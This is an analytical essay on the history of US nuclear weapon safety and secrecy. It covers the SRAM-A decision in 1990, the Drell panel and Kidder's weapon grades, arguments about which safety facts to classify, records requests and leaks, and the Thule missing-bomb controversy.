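The breakthrough came partly by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, he reportedly asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and said he would raise it with Watkins on a trip they were about to take. Moe soon briefed Watkins and the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy be there. Peurifoy's boss refused to approve the travel. Sandia's new president, Albert Narath, one of the two vice presidents who had opposed the refit in 1974, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting but eventually let him go.

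That autumn the new safety committee ordered a study of the SRAM-A. Barker, the committee's co-chairman, required the study to estimate specific probabilities, although the Department of Energy had long held that nobody could calculate them for these weapons.

The order of events in 1990 matters for judging what finally forced a decision. Several of the dates below come from *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress by Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory.

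- **27 February:** The directors of the weapons laboratories raise safety concerns before a House panel.
- **3 May:** Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee write to Watkins about an independent expert review.
- **23 May:** The Senate Armed Services Committee holds a hearing on the defense budget at which the safety issue comes up.
- **23–29 May:** The *Washington Post* publishes six articles by R. Jeffrey Smith, revealing that the Pentagon has decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert.
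- **8 June:** Cheney orders the missile off alert bombers until the safety study is complete.
- **December:** Cheney makes the ban on loading the missile in peacetime permanent, and the Drell panel publishes its report.

According to Stevens, the joint study reported in July and found the missile's safety inadequate. The date is uncertain, because the Drell panel's report still described a SRAM-A study as under way. The study's conclusion is the best support for Sandia's case because it matched the Department of Energy's, even though Barker had set the study's terms, using a method the department had opposed.

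### What forced the decision

Publicity best explains the timing of Cheney's order. The Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert, then reversed itself ten days after the last article. New technical evidence can't account for the change, because the study was not finished.

The end of the Cold War made it easier to do without the missile. But six months after the Berlin Wall opened, the *Post* reported that the Pentagon was still keeping the SRAM-A on alert, so the thaw had not been enough to change the Pentagon's policy. Watkins told the *Post* that he had used the dispute to get the Pentagon to agree to the new safety committee. His support gave the engineers an ally in the cabinet, but a year after Glenn's visit the missiles were still on the bombers, and Watkins's support had produced only a committee and some studies.

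Publicity cannot explain everything that happened that year, because the House committee was already arranging its expert review three weeks before the first article. Smith's reporting also relied partly on the laboratory directors' testimony. Stevens dismisses as "nonsensical" the idea that the directors brought about the outcome, and says they were caught unprepared. Kidder, however, writes that the panel resulted from what the directors told the House in February, and the dates support him. Stevens may misremember the hearings, since he names Roger Batzel as Livermore's director when John Nuckolls had the job.

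Laboratory directors who wanted to keep testing had good reason to tell Congress that some warheads needed redesigning. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that warhead safety became the laboratories' main argument against a comprehensive nuclear test ban during 1990. This interest in testing may help explain why the laboratories became more outspoken just as the Cold War was ending, though it does not make the concern about the SRAM-A false.

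The persistence of a few engineers was necessary to overcome the Pentagon's resistance. Without it, there would have been no burned circuit boards for Glenn to hear about and no file for reporters to uncover. But Stevens's own history shows that some of the resistance came from within Sandia, where managers made the first refusal and the president toned down a warning fifteen years later. Some officers helped, including Brodie while he was still in uniform. Hundreds of briefings had not taken the SRAM-A off alert, but Cheney did so within about two weeks of the first newspaper story. The joint study might have forced him to act a few months later anyway, so publicity may have only hastened the decision.

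### The Drell panel as a model of cleared review

Drell's two colleagues were Charles Townes, a Nobel-winning physicist who had often advised the government, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They had access to classified information and did not answer to the Pentagon or the Department of Energy, though some of the designs they were reviewing came from Foster's former laboratory. They put their assessment of individual weapons in a classified section, and the rest of the report was public.

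The public part disclosed that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system and only a quarter had insensitive explosive. It named the SRAM-A and explained what was wrong with it. It also explained that the W88 warheads on the Navy's new Trident II missile sat around a rocket motor that could detonate. The Navy could use insensitive explosive if it accepted seven warheads per missile instead of eight, perhaps 10 percent less range, or slightly less powerful warheads. A reader without a clearance could form an opinion about whether the added safety justified the reduced performance.

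The panel thought the existing review groups had conflicts of interest. The service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who found a serious fault might be criticizing the people who would decide on his next promotion. The panel proposed "red teams" for every weapon in the stockpile or under development, to look for dangers the designers had missed. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon would be allowed to serve on its team, and a team could take unresolved disputes with the designers as far as the two cabinet secretaries.

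These teams would still have come from inside the weapons program. Los Alamos and Livermore would each have led the review of the other's designs, so each would have been checked by a rival with an incentive to find faults. But the panel gave the main responsibility for exposing defects in the complete weapon to Sandia, which engineered the electrical safety systems for both laboratories. The panel also wanted a small committee of senior civilians and retired officers, more removed from the program, to report directly to the secretaries.

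The panel's most important proposal was that, in any dispute, the burden of proof should fall on those who say that a weapon is safe. A lack of evidence that it is dangerous should not be enough. Sandia said, for example, that nobody could predict what the SRAM-A's warhead would do in a fire. Under the panel's rule, that uncertainty is sufficient reason to take the weapon off the aircraft. If critics instead have to prove that it is dangerous, the weapon stays on, and officials can ask for another study whenever the last one is inconclusive.

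The panel did not apply its own rule consistently. It said the government lacked the data for a credible safety analysis of some weapons, and it wanted more data on whether the Trident II and its W88 warhead met modern standards. Under the rule, that would have been a reason to stop deploying them until someone had shown that they did. Instead the panel recommended an urgent policy review to weigh the risk against the cost and delay of a redesign. This may have been right, since the rule does not specify what to do when withdrawing a weapon is itself dangerous, or how much proof is enough. The panel acknowledged that the question "How safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer.

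### Kidder's grades

The panel had kept its verdicts on individual weapons secret. Seven months later, Kidder published a grade for every weapon in the stockpile. The grades were part of his unclassified answer to Senator Edward Kennedy and other members of Congress, who had asked him how many nuclear tests the government would need to fix its safety problems.

He graded each warhead by whether it had modern electrical isolation, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, which has a metal shell meant to hold molten plutonium in a fuel fire. The table groups the 30 stockpiled warhead types he graded.

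| Grade | Safety features | Warhead types |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Electrical isolation and insensitive explosive; an A also requires a fire-resistant pit | 10 |
| C+, C or C− | Some improved protection, most often electrical isolation alone | 8 |
| D | None of the three | 12 |

Kidder gave the SRAM-A's warhead a D and both Trident warheads a C. He left one old artillery shell ungraded because soldiers could store its two nuclear components apart, which made it as plainly safe as the early bombs with removable cores.

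Kidder could publish these grades because they depend on which parts a warhead contains, not on how it behaves in an accident. This is also their main weakness, because readers cannot learn from a grade how likely a detonation is, how many of the weapons exist or how often crews move them. Kidder wrote that the older weapons were not necessarily unsafe, only below modern standards. Still, anyone could now see which weapons lacked a protection that the government considered important and ask why they lacked it.

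Kidder's report also let readers check the Drell panel's work. He pointed out that the panel had concentrated on the new W88 and largely overlooked the older W76, which raised the same concern about explosives beside a rocket motor and was deployed in far larger numbers. Kidder and the panel also disagreed about remedies. The panel wanted fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile loaded on aircraft. Kidder preferred to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and keep loaded aircraft away from busy runways, which would reduce the risk without any redesign. The panel also wanted research into radically safer designs, such as warheads that keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until they are armed. Kidder thought these would need a very large number of nuclear tests for a doubtful benefit.

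According to von Hippel, Kidder and the panel disagreed over new designs because Kidder considered a test ban an important goal and the panel did not address the question. Von Hippel found little disagreement between them about the existing safety problems and the short-term fixes.

### What became of the recommendations

The government was quickest to adopt the changes that cost least. The Navy began attaching warheads to Trident II missiles after the missiles were in their submarine tubes instead of before. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy statement on the importance of weapon safety, which Stevens counts as carrying out half of one of the panel's recommendations. That September President George H. W. Bush took the whole bomber force off alert, which ended the situation that had worried Sandia's engineers since 1974.

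By July 1991 the government had retired, or was retiring, most of the weapon types that Kidder graded D, at the bottom of his list. The Pentagon had preferred roughly this solution in 1979, and no weapon had detonated in the meantime. However, the Navy never replaced the conventional explosive in its two types of Trident warhead, and both are still in service.

The safety committee that Moe had proposed lasted about five years. Stevens writes that the departments sent increasingly junior people to its meetings and that the Pentagon could always outvote the Department of Energy. In early 1994 officials suggested merging it with another committee to save time. Richard Hahn, who had represented the Department of Energy on the safety committee from the start, objected in writing that this would gut its safety work, but the merger went ahead that summer.

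## Which nuclear safety facts need to be secret

The Drell panel withheld its judgments of individual weapons, but Ray Kidder published grades for them. Officials usually defend secrecy by arguing that an enemy could use the information. That is plainly true of some safety information, such as the codes that unlock a weapon, but much harder to believe of a safety standard.

### What an enemy could do with safety information

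A government building its first weapons would want the results of American one-point safety tests, because they show how a real pit behaves when explosives compress it. A thief or saboteur would have to defeat the safety devices, and so would want to know how they work. Anyone planning an attack would want to know where the weapons are. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article, calls keeping such information from adversaries the "quintessential justification" for state secrecy.

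He also describes the mosaic argument, that facts which are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one manual might name the switch that arms a bomb and another the voltage that turns it, and only a reader with both could do much harm. Pozen objects that this argument sets no limit on what can be kept secret, and that the secrecy it supports also keeps citizens and allies from combining facts for better purposes.

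Stevens spent his career trying to make weapons safer, yet he supplied one of the best arguments for secrecy. In 1961, while finishing a joint safety report by the three weapons laboratories, he noticed that the manuals and training courses Sandia gave the armed services for future refits and bomb disposal described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail. He calls this an "Achilles heel". A soldier who wanted to set off a weapon without orders could have learned a good deal from the manuals. Stevens added an appendix to the report on the manuals for two hydrogen weapons, covering how much design detail they contained and how many copies the services would get. According to the National Security Archive, he recommended putting less detail in the manuals and letting fewer people read them.

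His worry began with a training exercise he saw as an Army officer in 1952 or 1953. The instructors, many of them engineering graduates, liked to wire "fiendishly clever" faults into a practice warhead for the trainees to find. During one simulated test, a technician saw a reading that meant battery power had arrived too early. He pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, and the detonator circuit fired. In a real warhead, hundreds of pounds of explosive would have killed everyone in the building.

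The exercise supports both sides. It showed Stevens what people could do with a thorough knowledge of the circuits. But the instructors had also found a hidden electrical path that the designers apparently had not anticipated, and they might never have found it if they had known less about the circuits. A group of furious officers went to Sandia to complain about the fault.

The case for secrecy is strongest when a weakness is serious and unfixed. A safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with certain metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but an Atomic Energy Commission official and the Pentagon's Carl Walske thought them inadequate, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on new hardware and procedures. Publishing the flaw before then would have shown any disaffected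 sailor on a Polaris submarine where to tamper. Once the flaw was fixed, keeping it secret mainly protected the Navy's reputation.

### What secrecy does to learning

Carl Carlson had trouble getting accident data from the armed services for Sandia's 1959 safety study. The National Security Archive calls the services "recalcitrant". Carlson recommended that the Pentagon set up a channel to tell the Atomic Energy Commission about every accident and incident. The Archive could not establish whether or when the Pentagon did so. If it did, the channel worked poorly, because reports of many incidents still never reached Sandia's safety engineers.

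When designers did hear about an incident, they could learn a lot from it. In 1962 four Mark 28 bombs came off an aircraft at an overseas base with their high-voltage ready/safe switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, who worked for Stevens, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in an Air Force junction box. The nut had connected a disused heating circuit to an arming line, which bypassed the cockpit control. The fault was in Air Force equipment, but it affected a bomb that Sandia had helped design, so neither organization could easily have found the cause alone. The Pentagon did not count the event as an accident. After Souder's success, Stevens writes, the Air Force invited his safety staff to take part almost automatically.

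If Scott Sagan is right, that cooperation was something of an exception. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan drew on formerly classified archives to argue that cover-ups and political maneuvering had limited what the military learned from its accidents and close calls. He checked this argument against later events. According to Robertson's review of the book, for example, he examined the 1973 alert, when American forces moved to a higher state of readiness, for signs that the military had learned from earlier mistakes.

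In the passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the safety failures "were not the product of incompetent organizations" but reflected the limits of what any organization can do about safety. This strengthens his objection to secrecy, because competent people could use the information to correct errors they don't otherwise know about.

Concern for reputation gives officials another reason to hide errors. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Eric Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, describes what followed the 1980 missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas. The Air Force blamed David Livingston, the airman who died, and said that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan that set off the fuel vapor. Jeff Kennedy, who had gone into the missile complex with him, strongly disputed this. The secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the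 Titan missile was "a perfectly safe system to operate".

Secrecy makes this kind of defensiveness easier to get away with, but does not cause it. Sandia's engineers once offered the Air Force a device that would keep a missile warhead's arming circuits open until it sensed a real launch. They tactlessly called it a "goofproofer" because it guarded against handling errors, and officers replied that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel. Both sides could discuss the weapons freely, so declassifying the files would not have made the officers less defensive, but it would have let outsiders judge whether the defensiveness was justified.

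The 1959 study contains a more respectable reason for wanting to keep the public calm. Carlson feared that a nuclear accident could bring "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". He was arguing for making weapons safer, not for hiding accidents. But an official who shared his fear had a motive to play down a near miss, and could sincerely believe that doing so protected the country.

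This fear would justify too much secrecy. Voters and allied governments might well have kept fewer bombers on alert if they had known about the risks, and that was their decision to make. An official who withholds evidence because it might change their minds has made the decision for them. Carlson's other fear, that an accident might look like the start of a nuclear war, is if anything a reason to tell people about accidents quickly.

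### Secrets people know about and secrets they don't

Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence from other officials and the public. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. He judges how deep a secret is by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learned it. Pozen took the basic distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to private dealings such as contracts.

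The design of a hydrogen bomb is a shallow secret, because everybody knows that the government has the drawings and will not release them. A much deeper secret was the possibility that one weapon's explosion could set off others nearby, for example in storage or aboard a bomber, which weapon engineers code-named POPCORN. According to the National Security Archive, Los Alamos scientists considered this possibility in 1960, then looked again in 1975 and wrote that "there may be a problem". People living near a bomber base could guess that a bomb's explosives might go off in a fire, but they had no reason to ask about a chain of explosions.

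Whether POPCORN counts as a deep secret depends on how broadly one describes it, a difficulty Pozen admits in his framework. His example is the wartime atomic bomb program. Everyone expected the government to be developing new weapons during a war, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one.

Deep secrets particularly damage oversight because people cannot challenge a decision they have never heard of. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is hard to request information without knowing that it exists. The official 1981 accident list probably made this worse, because its readers had little reason to suspect that the military also held a far longer secret record.

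*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* attributes two possible justifications for secrecy to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. One is that the secret is necessary. The other is what he calls second-order publicity, which means that the government may hide information if the decision to hide it is open to public debate. Necessity alone may not be enough. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska argues that needing a secret to protect its basic interests does not give a state the political authority to keep it.

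Nuclear secrecy meets Thompson's requirement only in part. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in a published law that anyone can criticize. But information in that category is secret from the moment it exists, so no official decides to hide a particular test result, and there is no such decision to debate. Citizens can argue about the whole category, but they are in no position to argue that a specific fact about a specific bomb should be taken out of it.

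Thompson accepts that some policies work only if nobody knows about them, and the Polaris flaw is a good example. If the Navy had announced that it was keeping secret a way for one sailor to launch a missile, sailors might have started looking for it. The Navy could still have published a general rule requiring it to keep such flaws secret until it had repaired them and to report them to Congress by a deadline. The public could have debated that rule without learning about any particular flaw.

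### Sorting the facts by kind

| Kind of fact | What an adversary gains from publication | What an overseer loses from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring and codes | Help in firing, disabling or copying a weapon | Little, provided that independent engineers can see the wiring |
| Accident counts | Almost nothing from a total, more from locations and unrepaired faults | A sense of how often safeguards fail |
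| Safety standards | Nothing about any particular weapon | A way to tell what officials mean by "safe" |
| Whether each weapon meets the standards | A list of the weapons most worth tampering with | The answer to the main question |
| Internal dissent | A hint about where to look for a weakness | Warning that experts dispute the official assurance |

Secrecy about wiring and codes is easy to justify, because no legislator needs to know a code and few could use a circuit diagram. The main danger is that officials will withhold the wiring details from engineers who need them, as the 1962 investigation illustrates.

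Accident totals and safety standards are the easiest facts to justify publishing. The government has published both, which suggests that officials eventually saw little danger in doing so. Locations are harder to justify publishing, but people in a nearby town have a stronger claim to know them than the general public does. In March 1958, after a nuclear accident at an American air base in Morocco, George Vest, a political adviser to the US command in Europe, warned that accidents would become more likely as stockpiles there grew. He thought that local officials, as well as American diplomats, should be ready for them.

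Publishing a standard also shows people that officials accept some risk, which can be uncomfortable. Stevens thought the public should hear it anyway. He disliked soothing phrases such as "vanishingly small" and wrote that risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

Whether each weapon meets the standards is the hardest question in the table, because the answer is useful to both the public and a saboteur. In the late 1970s Sandia's engineers identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs and the warheads of two air-defense weapons, Nike Hercules and Genie. A saboteur could have used that list to choose a target, though he would still have needed to reach a guarded weapon and start a severe fire or something similar. The same four were still a concern when R. N. Brodie reviewed the program in 1987, and the public could not read his review until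 2014.

Officials could reasonably have kept the list secret for a year or two while they repaired or withdrew the weapons. Keeping it secret while the problem went on for most of a decade is much harder to defend. Pozen's question about timing matters here because people who learn of a risk only after officials have decided what to do about it cannot influence the decision. Even the weapons laboratory could lose track of which weapons had been modified. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services had installed a safety modification on time, and the two Goldsboro bombs had not yet received theirs when they fell.

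Dissent is different because officials can disclose its existence without its technical content. When the Army planned to deploy the Pershing II missile, its computerized launch exercises were to run the countdown to one second before takeoff. Stevens formally dissented because he thought this could let somebody deliberately launch a missile without authority. An Army captain, John Wagner, then found a remedy, to fit the missile's first stage with a safety device that needed a coded signal.

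A public notice that a Sandia safety expert had dissented over unauthorized launch would have given a saboteur a hint. It would also have helped Soviet diplomats, because the missile was at the center of a bitter political fight in Europe. A confidential notice to Congress would have carried far less risk. Pozen argues that experts can speak frankly as long as the content of their discussion stays private, which responds to officials who might object that experts will hold back if outsiders may hear about it. Supreme Court justices, for example, talk freely in conferences that everybody knows they hold. Similarly, a department could report that its experts disagreed about a missile like the SRAM-A without revealing who said what.

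### Three judgments of the same history

Officials disagreed about how secret Stevens's history of weapon safety should be. He drafted it as Official Use Only, a marking for unclassified papers that are not meant for the public. Sandia thought the full text too detailed for that marking, and the Department of Energy later thought the same of his shortened version. The National Security Archive argues that the low original marking casts doubt on whether the deleted passages are sensitive.

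That inference is fair but not conclusive. The department can legally change a marking, and a later reviewer may notice something an earlier one missed. The mosaic argument also applies better to a 280-page history than to most documents, because Stevens had gathered four decades of scattered facts in one place. He seems to have accepted Sandia's decision for roughly that reason, writing that the "comprehensive level of detail" called for a higher classification.

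Stevens's own record suggests otherwise. He had wanted circuit details taken out of the manuals in 1961, so he was unlikely to be careless about what might help an insider. He also tells readers that the classified version contains more detail and "the outcomes of certain contentious but classified events". Circuit details could help a saboteur, but it is less clear how learning who won an argument between Sandia and the Pentagon would. A congressional committee would find that information very useful.

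The Goldsboro section shows how a rule can make a fact secret whether or not disclosing it is dangerous. A Department of Energy guide issued in 1997, while Stevens was writing, classified any "elaboration above and beyond" the official summary of an accident. The Goldsboro summary left out the switch that prevented an explosion, so the guide made the switch secret. Stevens copied the official paragraph into his unclassified version and wrote that he could not comment on what engineers had found when they examined the bombs. By the time he finished in 2001, Chuck Hansen's account of the switch had been on a public website for almost a year.

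The department released Sandia's step-by-step analysis of both bombs in 2021, but afterward it still kept its deletions in Stevens's pages on Goldsboro. The deletions may protect some detail that isn't in the Sandia report, but nobody without a clearance can check. The Archive was appealing the deletions when it posted the history.

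## What outsiders learn from released documents, leaks and physical traces

The National Security Archive's appeal of the deletions in Stevens's history was a late stage of a Freedom of Information Act request. Anyone can request a record from a federal agency under the act, even without a security clearance, and the agency must release it or give a legal reason for withholding it. Much of the public evidence about nuclear weapon accidents came out this way. Most of the rest came from people who talked to reporters, and from wreckage and contamination that officials could not hide. Nearly all of this evidence arrives late, and it can make an accident look either worse or better than it was.

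### How a records request works

1. The requester describes the record closely enough for the agency's staff to find it.
2. Reviewers go through it and consult any other department whose secrets it may contain. The law allows 20 working days for a first answer, but reviews of nuclear records can take years.
3. The reviewers redact the passages they judge exempt. The exemptions that matter most here cover classified information and information that another law, such as the Atomic Energy Act, requires the agency to withhold.
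4. A requester who thinks the reviewers deleted too much can appeal within the agency, and after that can sue.

Requesters search earlier releases for the titles of other documents to ask for. Stevens's history, for example, lists more than 200 reports, many still classified. Someone who knows of a particular classified document can also ask for a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency reconsiders whether the document still needs to be secret. The Archive obtained Sandia's 1959 safety study and Brodie's 1987 review this way.

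The National Security Archive asked for Stevens's history in March 2014 and posted it in November 2022, 21 years after he finished it. The same request produced the laboratories' joint safety report of 1961, by then 61 years old.

Appeals can recover much of what reviewers first withhold. In 1985 James Miller, a State Department historian, wrote a secret study of the crashes at Palomares and Thule, because the department wanted to know what its embassies could learn from them. After an appeal, a panel released most of what the department had withheld, keeping only two deletions, both about Thule. Gray shading in the released copy marks the restored passages, so readers can see how much the first reviewers withheld unnecessarily. According to the National Security Archive, these passages include material on the clean-up at Palomares and on negotiations over American nuclear access. Appeals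 cannot recover lost documents, however, and the department apparently could not find some of those that Miller had attached.

### Reading around the deletions

Reviewers who release the same document years apart seldom delete exactly the same words. A reader who compares the copies can fill gaps in one from the other and see what an earlier reviewer considered sensitive. For example, the 2021 copy of Sandia's main Goldsboro report includes much of what the 2014 copy lacked.

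When only one copy of a document is available, readers have to guess the deleted words from the context and the length of the gap. The Archive's editor noticed that the term "sealed-pit" fit both the length and the context of several gaps in the Joint Chiefs' papers of 1958. But the same papers print that term openly elsewhere. Either the reviewers were inconsistent or the guess is wrong, and the papers don't show which.

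Even a full release can make an accident seem more dangerous than it was to someone who reads only the early findings. In December 1964, at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota, repeatedly removing and replacing a fuse set off a small rocket, which knocked loose the section containing the warhead. The section fell 75 feet to the silo floor. The Sandia report on the accident, which Government Attic obtained in 2021, shows that the Air Force was prepared to lift the warhead out without waiting for the people who knew its design. A laboratory official advised against it. The investigators at first feared that the warhead's explosives had fractured, but a later inspection found no cracks.

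Released files are also an unrepresentative sample. They cover only events that somebody wrote down, in papers that an office kept and a requester thought to ask for. Crews often did not record their mistakes, so the files make weapon handling look too safe. Requesters, however, mostly ask about accidents and not about the thousands of weapon movements on which nothing happened, which has the opposite effect. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

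### Crashes in other people's countries

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Seven airmen died. Explosives went off in some of the four hydrogen bombs, contaminating the area with plutonium, and another bomb fell into the Mediterranean and stayed lost for several months. (The Archive writes that the explosives in three bombs exploded. The Danish historian Svend Aage Christensen, who looked more closely at what became of the weapons, says two.)

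Spain's government did not want to publicize the accident. It asked the Americans to avoid mentioning the nuclear aspect, which suited their policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. But reporters could see that the Americans were searching for something, and Air Force press officers eventually acknowledged that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb".

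Two years later, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, which was under Danish rule. The bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. Denmark had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, so the crash raised the question of why the bomber was there. According to the Archive, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 over Thule at all hours to watch the early-warning radar station and, if it went silent, report whether an attack had destroyed it.

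The public did not learn this for many years, and the contamination helped reveal it. Former Thule workers who feared that it had made them ill pressed for records. *Denmark's Thulegate* recounts that declassified American documents then revealed the bomber's mission, which pushed the Danish government to review its own files. In June 1995 it gave parliament a four-page report confirming that the non-nuclear policy had been violated. A month later the United States privately acknowledged that it had also kept nuclear weapons on the ground at Thule. *The investigation*, another account, describes how the affair damaged public confidence so much that the Danish government commissioned a study from an outside institute and opened its files to the researchers.

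Physical traces can show that a weapon broke open and roughly how much material escaped, and a foreign government can demand explanations that local residents could not get by themselves. The traces reveal much less about how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. At Goldsboro, no measurement a neighbor could have taken would have shown the position of the ready/safe switch. Like the official accident list, traces underrepresent near misses that left no contamination.

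### The bomb that was not missing

In November 2008 the BBC journalist Gordon Corera reported that the Americans could account for only three of the four Thule bombs, and that they had concealed the real purpose of an underwater search in the summer of 1968. Greenland's foreign minister said this was not new. AFP's *Greenland confirms nuke went missing under ice in 1968* (2008) reports him saying that his government had known for some time that the search had failed to find one of the bombs. The Danish foreign minister asked the Danish Institute for International Studies to examine the documents.

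*The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen 2009) is a model of how to work with censored papers. Christensen compared 348 documents that the BBC's Corera had obtained from the Department of Energy in 2001 with 317 that the department had released in 1994, after a request from an association of Thule workers. The two sets largely overlapped, and the BBC had used none of the few important new documents. Danish media had been reporting versions of the missing-bomb story since 1987.

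The story had some basis. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb called the primary sets off a second stage, called the secondary. Six days after the crash, an Air Force team reported "convincing evidence" that the explosives of at least three bombs had detonated. It had found parachute packs from all four bombs, but parts of only three secondaries. Nobody could later match any secondary parts to the fourth bomb's serial number. According to The Copenhagen Post, a July 1968 document ordered staff not to tell foreigners that the underwater operation included a search for a "missing weapon part".

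Christensen put the documents in date order and found several reasons to think that all four bombs had been destroyed:

- Searchers recovered the gas reservoirs from the tails of all four bombs close to the point of impact, so all four had broken up.
- The secondary parts they collected weighed 94 percent as much as three complete secondaries. Many of these parts were small, unnumbered and widely scattered. Recovering nearly all of three shattered secondaries would have been remarkable, but the same weight is only about 70 percent of four.
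- American officials asked Sandia to calculate how one particular component would sink. The drag figures that Sandia used fit a cylinder with rounded ends, not a bomb.

He concluded that the Americans had used the submersible to look for the uranium core of one secondary, a rod or pipe perhaps half a meter long, which he nicknamed the marshal's baton. They had been secretive about the search, as the BBC reported, but they were not looking for a bomb.

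The remaining puzzle was the amount of plutonium. American officials had told the Danes in 1968 that about 6 kilograms were "involved in the accident". Popular reference works gave 6 kilograms as the minimum for a single weapon, so four weapons would have held at least 24. People reasonably asked where the other 18 had gone. It seemed that either a bomb was missing or the contamination was far worse than officials admitted.

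The reference works were wrong about bombs of that period, which used a lot of uranium and relatively little plutonium. After weeks of reading, Christensen found a figure of about 2 kilograms per early weapon in the disarmament literature. He then noticed two lines that reviewers had left uncensored in the handwritten minutes of a February 1968 meeting in Washington. From three figures in those lines, he calculated that the four bombs contained about 7.5 kilograms of plutonium in total, or just under 2 each. That roughly matched estimates of how much plutonium the explosions had released. The official figure was somewhat low, but nowhere near 18 kilograms had disappeared.

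In this case, secrecy had hidden a reassuring fact. The plutonium content of a bomb was Restricted Data, so officials could give the Danes a nearly correct total but could not explain why it was enough for four weapons. When Danish health officials asked for more information in 1988, an American diplomat likened their chances of getting it to the chance that every oxygen molecule in the room would gather in one corner. In 1995, the United States stated in writing that the four weapons had "contained a total of about 6 kg of plutonium", but Christensen writes that hardly anybody believed the figure.

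He concludes that no bomb is missing, and the recovered reservoirs make it very hard to believe that a complete one survived. His identification of the baton is more speculative, because it depends partly on his reading of terms that none of the experts seemed to recognize, and because the fuller inventories of recovered parts remain secret.

Christensen's study did not end the argument. *Vore Kommentarer til DIIS Rapporten 2009:18*, published by the workers' association Foreningen af Strålingsramte Thulearbejdere, contains comments by a man who was at Thule during the crash and the first two weeks of the clean-up. He stressed that Christensen, unlike him, had not lived and worked in Greenland. An article in the Copenhagen Post described the study but still called the BBC's evidence "compelling".

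Witnesses had added to the confusion. William Chambers, a former Los Alamos weapon designer, told the BBC of disappointment at "a failure to return all of the components". Unnamed officials then apparently confirmed that the Americans had abandoned "a weapon", a different and vaguer claim. A *New York Times* blog paraphrased Chambers as saying that the United States could not find "that H-bomb", though he had not mentioned a bomb. Readers could check the documents against one another, but they could not question the anonymous officials about what they had seen.

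### Inspection grades and the incentive to leak

Leaks are much faster than records requests. The newspaper articles of 1990 appeared while officials were still deciding what to do about the SRAM-A. But leakers choose what to hand over, and usually have a view about what should happen next. Outsiders can correct for this more easily if they can compare the leak with routinely published information.

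For decades the Pentagon let the public find out the overall results of inspections that graded how well military units operated, maintained and guarded nuclear weapons, without the security-sensitive details. According to an Associated Press story carried by CBS News in July 2017, these results were the starting point for the AP's reporting in 2013 and 2014 on security lapses and other failings in the Air Force's missile force.

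In March 2017 the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their instruction on nuclear inspections, which led the Air Force to begin classifying the grades. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* reports that both passing and failing grades are classified, and that units may no longer mention a good result even in an award citation. The instruction is unclassified, but its distribution is limited, so the public cannot read it. According to CBS News, the change followed a secret recommendation from the Pentagon's reviews of problems in the nuclear force.

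An Air Force spokesman said the purpose of classifying inspection grades was to avoid "revealing potential vulnerabilities to adversary forces". This is partly convincing, since a failing grade could point to a badly guarded base. Passes would have to be classified too, because if the Air Force announced every pass, the lack of an announcement would reveal a failure. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists replied that decades of publication had caused no reported harm, and suspected that the Air Force wanted to avoid embarrassment. The lack of reported harm is limited evidence, because the public might never hear about a spy who had used a published grade. But the Air Force could have addressed its concern by publishing each grade after the unit had fixed the problem and passed a new inspection.

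Reporters now have to rely on leaks for these results. Someone worried about a unit is more likely to leak a failure than a pass, so the policy may leave the public with a worse impression of nuclear units than the full set of grades would give.

### A safety board with one member

Outsiders also learn from official bodies that have access to secret sites and publish what they find. In the United States, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does this for the factories and laboratories that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988 out of concern about how well the Department of Energy was protecting workers and the public. The board covers the department's sites, such as the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, but not weapons aboard bombers and submarines.

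Sosson (2026), writing for the Department of Energy in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, explains that the Board's legal mission is to give the Secretary of Energy independent analysis, advice and recommendations. The Board cannot give orders. According to Exchange Monitor, the department may reject a formal recommendation but must respond publicly. Outsiders therefore learn that experts with access saw a problem, and what the department intends to do about it.

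By law the Board has five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. DNFSB rules allow no more than three from one political party. The Board lost its quorum of three in early 2025. On 18 October the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that a 2020 law stops most members from staying on after their terms expire.

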